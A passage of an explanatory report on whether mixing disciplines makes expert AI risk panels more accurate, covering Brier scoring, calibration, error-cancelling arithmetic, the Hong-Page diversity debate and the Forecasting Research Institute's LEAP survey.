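# Does disciplinary diversity make AI risk assessments more accurate?

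## What AI risk panels estimate and how their accuracy is judged

An AI risk assessment describes the harms AI could cause, how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Most of these harms have too short a record to calculate odds from past cases, so governments and research groups rely on panels of experts, often recruited from several fields, such as computer science, security, law, economics and ethics. Organisers usually expect this mix to improve the panel's judgment. Testing that expectation takes care because panels produce different kinds of output, and accuracy means something different for each.

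### What a panel produces

A panel's simplest output is a list of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types, from unfair discrimination to failures among interacting AI agents. The database contains no likelihoods or severities. The natural measure of such a list is its coverage, meaning the share of real risks it identifies. Nobody has the full set of real risks, so researchers compare one list with a larger one. The average framework covered eight of the 24 types, the narrowest covered one and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from AI agents interacting with each other. These figures probably overstate coverage, because the 24 types would omit any risk that all 74 frameworks missed. Coverage also doesn't account for false alarms, so a panel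 can raise it by listing everything its members can think of.

Other panels attach numbers to the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists about the same 24 types of risk in late 2025. For each risk, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the specialists put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before, and they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. This method is called expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, usually probabilities,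 from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same technique, already familiar in the nuclear power industry, to turn AI systems' measured abilities into inputs for a risk model.

Probability estimates are accurate if they match what later happens, and comparing panels' estimates requires knowing exactly what question each panel was asked. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues note that one of those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

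A panel may also write a summary judgment for decision-makers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is written for policymakers who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Such a summary is right if its readers end up believing what the evidence supports, with a correct sense of how much remains unknown, but that is hard to check. One reason, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gave at a conference reported on by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), is that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Careful wording can also make a judgment impossible to test. In the brief behind the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors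 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the 40 members of a UN panel neither predicted severe loss of control over AI nor treated the uncertainty as evidence of safety. That position may well be right, but no later event could show it to be wrong.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers most often use the Brier score to judge accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better.

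- 80% on an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 80% on an event that does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for someone who knows nothing about the questions.

Calibration is a narrower idea, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Good calibration is valuable but not sufficient. Suppose 20 out of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who knows only that overall rate and gives every event 20% is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help distinguish one event from another. A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which four happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.07 compared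 with 0.16 for the first. Tetlock calls the ability to tell events apart in this way resolution. A new member could improve a panel's calibration without changing its resolution.

### Why long-run AI risk has no score yet

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares an estimate of AI risk from experts with one from AI models. In May and June 2026, the institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked a standing panel of experts for the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The experts' estimate was 2%. Four leading AI models answered a similar question in September, and their median estimate was 6%.

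Nobody can yet say which figure is closer. The date is almost 25 years away, and even then there will be only one outcome to score. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 2% earns a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 6% earns 0.0036, a difference far too small to distinguish skill from luck. And if governments act on a forecast of 20% and remove the danger, the absence of a catastrophe does not count against the forecaster.

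The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its odds from them, and that such estimates lack the justification policymakers need. Saeri and colleagues partly agree, describing their averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But they also compare those averages with the levels of risk that risk managers would call intolerable, which makes sense only if the averages are at least somewhat informative about the real risk.

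### Three substitutes for a score

Researchers who want some check on accuracy have turned to short-run questions, which have clear answers within a few years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such questions have a debatable connection to catastrophe, while the questions that bear most directly on it take decades to settle. They propose clusters of early indicators, each strongly linked to the long-run outcome and overlapping little with the rest. For a scenario in which AI upends white-collar work by 2040, forecasters would use several separate warning signs that they can check well before then. Choosing the signs still depends on informed hunches.

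Results so far give little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in the 2022 existential risk tournament, participants' accuracy on questions with known outcomes had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. It is still unclear whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

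A second approach uses questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. The best-known version is Cooke's Classical Model, which *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes and re-examines. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the high one. If the expert is calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The analyst scores how closely the expert's results match this pattern and, separately, how narrow the expert's ranges are, which identifies experts who stay calibrated by giving wide ranges.

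The results depend heavily on the test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated. Related questions worsen the problem, because one surprise can make many answers wrong at once. Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the usual scoring rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

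*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that test questions should closely resemble the real ones, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw them from. The choice of test questions could also bias a comparison between disciplines, since questions about AI test results would favour machine-learning researchers and questions about past arms races would favour historians.

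The remaining substitute is agreement with other panels. People often use it informally. Saeri and colleagues, for example, note that their averages lie within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. Karger and colleagues advocate a stricter form, reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams get a score within days, even on a question about the year 2100. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a trial in which participants tried to match the predictions of superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of unusually accurate forecasts, whatever their field. The participants' answers were slightly less accurate than those of people whose pay depended on real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

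Two panels can agree because they share a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Karger and colleagues call agreement a "silver-standard" measure and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes. It suits mixed panels especially poorly, because two groups with the same training will tend to agree and so look accurate, while a group with varied training may score worse because of the disagreement its organisers wanted.

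### What disciplinary diversity means

Disciplinary diversity is the range of fields in which a panel's members have trained and worked. It is distinct from diversity of nationality, gender, employer, or opinion, and from the mix of specialists and generalists. Two computer scientists from Kenya and Japan, for example, differ in nationality but not in discipline. Karger and colleagues treat the right mix of generalists and specialists, and the right amount of variation in viewpoints, as open problems.

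Real panels combine disciplinary diversity with other kinds of diversity. Bengio and colleagues describe their more than 100 contributors as representing "diverse perspectives and disciplines", but national governments and international organisations chose the members of the advisory panel. Saeri and colleagues sought variety in expertise, region and type of employer, and recruited in 37 countries. If such a panel made accurate assessments, no one could tell whether its mix of disciplines was the reason. To isolate the effect of discipline, a researcher would have to compare panels that differ only in their members' fields.

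### Three ways of using a mixed group

An organiser can ask each panel member privately for a numerical estimate and average the answers. The members don't need to understand one another, and a lawyer's or virologist's knowledge affects the result only through the estimate that person gives.

An organiser can instead have the members exchange reasons first and then answer separately. The Delphi method does this through repeated anonymous rounds, with the group's answers and reasons shared between rounds. Anonymity is meant to limit conformity and deference to status. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds, and 214 of the 272 participants completed them all. Participants rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the group rating any one risk may have been much less mixed than the whole panel. Exchanging reasons also does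 not always bring people's views closer together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, and neither group persuaded the other much.

The third method is to write a joint report. For the *International AI Safety Report*, outside specialists review early drafts, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined version. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. Members who disagree have to settle on shared wording, so readers cannot tell what each would have said alone. Evidence about one of these methods does not necessarily apply to another. Even if averaging lawyers' and engineers' forecasts reduces error, a chapter they write together may not be more accurate.

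### The rival claims

The calibration argument for mixed panels is that people's training shapes both the evidence they know and the mistakes they tend to make. An engineer may extrapolate from test results and an economist from earlier technologies. If one guesses too high and the other too low, averaging their estimates cancels some of the error. This works only if the disciplines err in different directions, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

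Disciplinary diversity could help a panel identify more risks even if it doesn't make anyone's probability estimates more accurate. A security researcher and a labour economist look for different harms, so together they should find risks that either would miss alone. A sceptic could reply that a good checklist might find the same risks more cheaply, and that some of the extra risks a diverse panel lists will be padding.

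Others expect that mixing disciplines will mainly make it harder for panel members to work together, leading to delays, misunderstandings and lost output. Members may use the same word to mean different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which for some writers means that a model should not leak its training data and for others means freedom from government surveillance. On this view, an organiser should choose people more for their forecasting records and less for their fields. All three claims could be true of the same panel, which might find more risks than a group of computer scientists, estimate them slightly better, and take twice as long.

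## How averaging across disciplines cancels errors

Averaging an engineer's forecast with an economist's can cancel part of both errors, and a short equation shows how much. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for committees of neural networks, which are programs that learn to make predictions from examples. The social scientist Scott Page later applied it to groups of people, calling it the "diversity prediction theorem".

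### The error identity

For any set of forecasts of one quantity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the forecasts around their average

The identity holds because each member's error is the error of the panel's average plus the member's difference from that average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the panel, because differences from an average always do. The members' average squared error therefore equals the panel's squared error plus the variance, which is the identity rearranged. Since a variance is never negative, the panel's squared error can't exceed its members' average squared error, though it can easily exceed the best member's.

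Suppose an event has a true chance of 40% and three engineers forecast 20%, 25% and 30%. The organiser replaces the third engineer with someone from another field, who forecasts either 60% or 0%.

| Forecasts | Panel average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225 |
| 20, 25, 60 | 35 | 341.7 | 316.7 | 25 |
| 20, 25, 0 | 15 | 741.7 | 116.7 | 625 |

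Both newcomers are less accurate than the engineer they replace, and both make the panel more diverse. The one who says 60% improves the panel a great deal because that forecast is too high and the others are too low. The one who says 0% is too low, like the engineers, so the added variance doesn't make up for the added error. An organiser who doesn't know the true chance can't tell which newcomer improves the panel.

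More variance does not guarantee less error, because both terms on the right-hand side of the equation depend on the same forecasts, so nobody can raise one and hold the other fixed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes a lecture in which Page told students that a crowd can only go badly wrong if its diversity is small. The third panel in the table is a counterexample, and Romaniega gives another, in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Page also made this point in a later book, warning that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

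Anyone can calculate the variance of a panel's estimates without knowing the right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to find the questions on which their networks did badly. Because the panel's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the variance. If three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 60%, their typical error must be at least about 26 percentage points, whatever the true chance is. But a low variance doesn't show that the errors are small, because members who share a strong bias can agree closely, and their average is then about as wrong as they are.

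### What the identity means for a Brier score

The Brier score is a squared error, so the identity applies to it directly. But the outcome is always 1 or 0, so all forecasts of a single event lie on the same side of the outcome. Errors cancel usefully when some forecasts are above the event's true probability and others are below it, and this only shows up over many questions.

If each event in a set has a 40% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 40% every time will average a Brier score of 0.24, because some of the events happen and some don't. Any other forecast adds the square of its distance from 40% to that score, so the three panels in the table would average 0.2625, 0.2425 and 0.3025. The second panel's squared error is a ninth of the first panel's, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.02, and detecting a gap that small takes many resolved questions.

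The identity in this form holds only for squared error and plain averages. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives equivalents for other scoring rules, each with its own way of combining forecasts. For the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does, that method is a geometric mean. Majority votes are not guaranteed to be even as accurate as the average voter. If three experts vote on whether a risk is serious, and each is independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

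### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

Adding people to a panel quickly reduces the random error in its average estimate, but only if their errors are independent. People with the same training tend to read the same papers and be surprised by the same events, so their errors are less likely to be independent.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest version assumes that all *n* forecasters are equally skilled, that they have no shared bias, and that every pair has the same error correlation *r*. (A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together and in proportion.) If one person's squared error averages *s*², the squared error of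 the panel's average is

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent forecasters it would be *s*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5 are equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or 1.9, independent forecasters. Five are equivalent to 1.7. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is two here, however many people the organiser recruits.

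Now suppose the twenty seats are split evenly between two fields, with a correlation of 0.5 within a field and 0.3 between fields. Each member has nine colleagues from the same field and ten from the other, so the denominator becomes 1 + 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 = 8.5, and the panel is equivalent to 2.35 independent forecasters. If the correlation between fields is only 0.1, it is equivalent to 3.1. The last column below shows the typical error of the panel's average when each member has a typical error of 20 points.

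| Panel of 20 | Independent forecasters it is worth | Typical error of its average |
|---|---|---|
| One field, correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.5 points |
| Two fields, 0.3 between them | 2.35 | 13.0 points |
| Two fields, 0.1 between them | 3.1 | 11.4 points |
| Twenty fully independent people | 20 | 4.5 points |

Adding a second field reduces the panel's typical error by between a tenth and a fifth, a real gain but far less than twenty independent people would provide. It also helps more than recruiting additional people from the same field. With a correlation of 0.3 between the fields, four people, two from each field, are exactly as accurate as twenty from a single field. Spreading the twenty seats over four fields instead of two, with the same correlation between fields, raises the effective number of independent people from 2.35 to 2.7.

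Adding a twenty-first member from the same field raises a single-field panel's effective number by 0.004, while adding one from a new field, with a correlation of 0.3 to everyone else, raises it by about 0.07. The outsider could add about three times as much if their forecast had a weight of more than one twenty-first in the average.

These correlations are illustrative. The result depends mainly on how much less correlated errors are between fields than within them, and people with different job titles don't necessarily make less correlated errors. A computer scientist and an economist who follow the same AI forecasters online may have more similar errors than two computer scientists who work on different problems.

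### Why a shared bias remains

The effective number describes only the part of the error that varies from person to person. Suppose every member, in every field, also guesses 15 points too low for the same reason. The typical error of the single-field panel's average then rises from 14.5 points to 20.9, compared with 19.9 or 18.8 for the two-field panels. Even with an unlimited number of otherwise independent forecasters, the average would be 15 points too low.

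Different groups can make errors in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel those errors. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so the average of their forecasts would also have been too low.

Averaging across disciplines can cancel biases that run in opposite directions. If engineers guess 15 points too high and economists 15 points too low, the average of a panel with equal numbers of each has no bias. With fifteen engineers and five economists, the average is still 7.5 points too high. If both fields guess too high, the panel's average will also be too high, by an amount between the two fields' biases.

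Bias and correlated error are hard to separate when there is only one question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. Averaging doesn't remove the error that everyone shares on that question, whether or not they would also share it on other questions.

### When a less accurate field is worth adding

We have so far assumed that newcomers are as skilled as the existing panellists, but an organiser may reasonably doubt this. Lawyers or historians might make larger errors, as well as different ones, on a question about AI capabilities.

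Take two forecasters without bias. The better one has a typical error of 1, the other has a typical error of *k*, and their error correlation is *r*. The squared error of their plain average is (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) / 4. It is smaller than the better forecaster's own squared error of 1 only if *k*² + 2*rk* is less than 3, which means that

*k* < −*r* + √(*r*² + 3)

When two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates is more accurate than using the first person's alone if the second person's typical error is less than 1.30 times the first's. For example, if a machine-learning researcher is typically 10 points off, adding a political scientist helps as long as the political scientist is typically less than 13 points off. If their errors are uncorrelated, the limit rises to 17.3 points. At a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 11.1 points, so the political scientist has to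 be almost as accurate as the researcher.

The limit is stricter for groups than for pairs of individuals. Averaging ten people from one field removes much of their personal error but not the error common to their field, so the errors of two fields' averages are more correlated than those of two individuals. If individual errors have a correlation of 0.5 within fields and 0.3 between them, the errors of two ten-person averages have a correlation of 0.55. Adding the second group as an equal half of the panel improves accuracy only if its members' typical errors are less than 1.27 times as large as the first group's. For one person from each field, the limit would be 1.46.

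Unequal weights relax these limits. The best weight for a less accurate forecaster is above zero as long as *k* is below 1/*r*, and zero beyond that point. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is twice the better forecaster's error. Krogh and Vedelsby found the same for their networks, where a network could be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight was zero.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

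Hong and Page (2004) make a much bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People often cite it in favour of mixed panels, but it concerns a different task, searching for the best solution to a problem.

Hong and Page began with a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule made up of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. The rule checked the points that many steps ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to an improvement. Members of a group took turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them could improve on the current point.

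There are 1,320 such rules. Hong and Page ranked them by how well each did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the random groups averaged 94.5 and the best groups 92.6, a gap of 1.9. The gap widened to 2.6 when steps could be up to 20 long (96.1 against 93.5) and narrowed to 0.9 with groups of twenty (94.7 against 93.8).

The random groups won because the best rules were nearly identical. In a replication reported in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019), all nine of the best rules on one ring used steps of both 4 and 12. Where one got stuck, the others usually did too. The rules in the random groups were also almost as good individually as the best ones. In one typical run of the original simulation, the best rule scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3.

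Hong and Page then proved a theorem meant to explain the result. It assumes that:

- no problem solver ever makes a solution worse
- no problem solver can always find the best solution alone
- whenever a solution is not the best one, somebody in the population can move on from it
- one problem solver is better on average than all the others

Under these assumptions, there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms a group of the best problem solvers. In the proof, an organiser draws problem solvers at random, with repeats allowed. A large enough random group will almost certainly include everyone it needs to reach the best solution. If the organiser instead draws a far larger pool and keeps only the top performers, they will all be copies of the single best problem solver, who by assumption sometimes fails.

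### Objections and replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both halves of the paper. She first gave a counterexample to the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, problem solvers can move back and forth between them and never reach the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial because it compares a group that is assumed to always succeed with an individual who is assumed to sometimes fail.

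Thompson also objected that the theorem's group of best problem solvers can consist entirely of copies of one solver. With six problem solvers to choose from, the theorem might compare fifty random draws with the best fifty out of 10,000 draws, all of them the same solver. Nobody hires that way, and even ten similar people painting a house would divide up the work, while ten copies of one program would all paint the same wall.

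Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but disputed their explanation. Groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the advantage came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

Part of this critique has not held up well. Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 different rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. They also traced Thompson's finding about maximally diverse groups to Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares rules position by position and so treats the same three steps in a different order as very different. When they instead built groups to include as many different step lengths as possible, these groups clearly beat the random ones. The advantage therefore came from covering more of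 the available methods, not from randomness.

How to handle ties is still disputed. Some defenders of the theorem say that a simple tie-breaking rule solves the problem. Romaniega replies that such a rule only chooses between two equally good solutions, while the problem is that nobody can get from either of them to the best one. Assuming instead that somebody can always make a strict improvement fixes the proof, but that assumption builds in the conclusion even more directly. Romaniega also constructs a rival theorem in which the group chosen for ability outperforms the diverse group, if members can disagree and one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse.

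The "best" rules in the original simulation were mostly lucky, which is a more damaging problem for anyone choosing experts. The values around the ring were random, so doing well on one ring did not predict doing well on another. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and good methods carried over from one ring to the next. Past a moderate level of smoothness, groups of the best rules outperformed randomly chosen groups, although the margin was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Diversity regained its lead when the rules could use a wider range of step lengths. The advantage also shifted from ability to diversity as groups got larger.

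These reversals make it hard to apply the model to any real group, because nobody knows how smooth a real problem is or how many methods exist for solving it. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) conclude from their replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

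### What carries over to probability estimates

Even if the theorem were beyond dispute, it would not apply to a panel that estimates probabilities. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* notes that Hong and Page's proof covers a class of hill-climbing problems, in which everyone can tell whether a new solution is better than the current one. The group keeps improvements and discards the rest, so an extra member can't make the result worse. A panel on AI risk can't sort estimates this way, because nobody can check who is right. If nine members put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and a tenth says 90%, the average rises to 13.5%.

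In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page attributes the gains in problem solving to the way people's tools combine, and distinguishes this from a portfolio effect. Averaging forecasts is much more like a portfolio, where one member's error offsets another's. The search model is a better guide to tasks where people recognise a good suggestion when they hear it, such as looking for ways an AI system could get around a safeguard.

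The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson argues that Hong and Page's results refute the idea that choosing the best individuals must, as a matter of logic, produce the best team. This modest lesson also applies to forecasting panels, as the arithmetic of correlated errors shows. Suppose the two best available forecasters are each typically 10 points off, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average is typically 9.5 points off. Replacing one of them with someone who is typically 12 points off, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the other's, reduces the average's typical error to 8.5 points. The swap no longer helps once the replacement's typical error exceeds about 14 points.

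A forecaster's good record is a reason to choose them only if the skill behind it carries over to new questions. If it does, a panel that passes over forecasters with better records for the sake of variety loses accuracy, but it loses little if their past success was mostly luck.

### Balancing diversity against accuracy

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they combine many models into one, and they can measure the effects far more precisely than anyone can with human panels. Wood and colleagues split the expected error of a combined prediction, apart from noise that no model could remove, into three parts:

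expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias here is the error that would remain if a model's predictions were averaged over many different sets of training data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one set to another. In a human panel, the nearest equivalents might be the slant of each person's field and chance differences in the evidence each person has read. Diversity is always subtracted in the error formula, but increasing it reduces the error only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximising diversity and treat the task as a trade-off among all three.

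Their experiments show both sides of this trade-off. When they added more models of the same kind, the average bias and variance stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity. Combinations of small neural networks were clearly more diverse than combinations of larger ones, but the larger networks gave better combined predictions because each was much more accurate on its own.

Whether the benefit of variety outweighs the loss in each model's reliability also depends on how many models are combined. Wood and colleagues compared two ways of combining decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple tests. One method, the random forest, is designed to make the trees more varied, which also makes each one less reliable. It did worse than the other method with only a few trees and better with many.

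Human panels should follow the same pattern if their errors behave as the simple formulas assume. For example, suppose close colleagues are each typically 10 points off, with an error correlation of 0.5, and members of a more varied group are each typically 12 points off, with a correlation of 0.2. With two members in each group, the colleagues' average is more accurate (typically 8.7 points off, against 9.3). With three, the two averages are almost equally accurate. With four or more, the varied group's average is more accurate, and with twenty it is typically 5.9 points off, against 7.2 for the colleagues.

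## How far disciplines differ in their forecasts about AI

Adding a second field to a panel cancels errors only to the extent that the two fields err differently. For most AI risks, nobody can measure this difference directly yet. Forecasts still give a clue, because experts in two fields who give the same forecast are wrong by the same amount, whatever the outcome. Surveys that ask experts in several fields the same questions therefore show roughly how much error a mixed panel could cancel.

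### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most useful of these surveys is LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it. In the panel's first few months, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, many of them at think tanks. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

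The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited:

- computer scientists with very high citation counts or top-rated conference papers
- economists who study AI and new technology, or who sit on a prominent panel of American economists
- people who had worked on leading AI models or at heavily funded AI companies
- research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy

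These lists held about 4,000 names, and roughly 7% of the people on them took part.

Each month the panellists answer five or six questions, all with detailed rules for deciding the answer. For a quantity, such as the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, they usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. For an event, they give a probability. The institute pays prizes for accuracy. The first three surveys, which began in June 2025, covered the general pace of AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

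### Small differences between groups

Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups in pairs on every forecast where a higher or lower figure clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the groups' views were identical, chance would produce about 20 such differences. The extra dozen may reflect a few real differences, but it is hard to tell because many of the comparisons involve the same people answering the same question for different years. Murphy and colleagues report no evidence that people's fields explain their disagreement.

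Experts' forecasts about AI differ widely. A quarter of the experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%. To measure disagreement across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues combined every expert's range into one distribution. They found that 51% of its variance came from differences between experts and 49% from experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

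Forecasts differed more when people were chosen for their forecasting record than when they were chosen from another field. Superforecasters differed significantly from experts on about 30% of forecasts, and they usually expected less progress. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. Superforecasters expected more progress on AI-discovered drugs, predicting that these would account for 45% of revenue, while experts predicted 25%.

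That gap has since narrowed on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. Panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The report treats the experts as a single group, so the evidence on separate fields still comes from the first three surveys.

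### What the panel could have missed

The groups are small enough that the survey could miss real differences between disciplines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers in the second survey. With 60 people in each of two groups, a statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap only if the gap is at least about half a standard deviation. On the share of work hours that involve generative AI in 2030, the middle half of experts' estimates ran from 9% to 30%, so half a standard deviation is roughly 8 percentage points. The test would detect a true gap of 4 points only a little more than a quarter of the time.

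But gaps of this size would leave most of the disagreement unexplained. If two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation, group membership accounts for about 6% of the variance in their forecasts. Comparisons with superforecasters revealed differences nearly four times as often, even though they were only slightly more precise because there were just 60 superforecasters. LEAP is good evidence that these four categories aren't the main source of disagreement, but weak evidence against differences of a few percentage points.

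The categories are also a poor match for disciplines. The institute sorted people by their current workplace, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. Many in the industry group are researchers. The 59% with citation data had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. Comparing these two groups therefore mostly means comparing people with similar training but different employers. Policy researchers may have trained in any discipline. Only the comparison of economists with computer scientists is clearly between disciplines, and the panel has no separate groups for lawyers, historians, biologists or philosophers.

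Recruitment may have made the groups more alike than the fields they come from. An economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month is unusual among economists. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, and their overall results barely changed. However, they compared the groups using unweighted answers, and reweighting cannot correct for traits they did not record.

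The institute also gives everyone historical data and background information with each question. This probably improves the forecasts, but it removes any difference that arises because specialists in one field know the data and those in another don't.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

One of LEAP's best-known results came from an oddly worded question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

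Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected that a forecast of how many people will choose an option is not the probability that the option is right. For example, someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also sure that most of the panel won't. The institute revised the post and the report.

The wording also matters for comparing fields, because groups with quite different views could give similar answers. Every group had to predict the same collective opinion, so a sceptical economist who knows that many panellists are enthusiasts should predict many votes for rapid progress.

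### Economists and AI specialists on growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran a longer survey, about the economy, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They group the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". Most of the economists study growth and technology in general rather than AI, which weakens the objection that the sample contains only economists with a special interest in AI.

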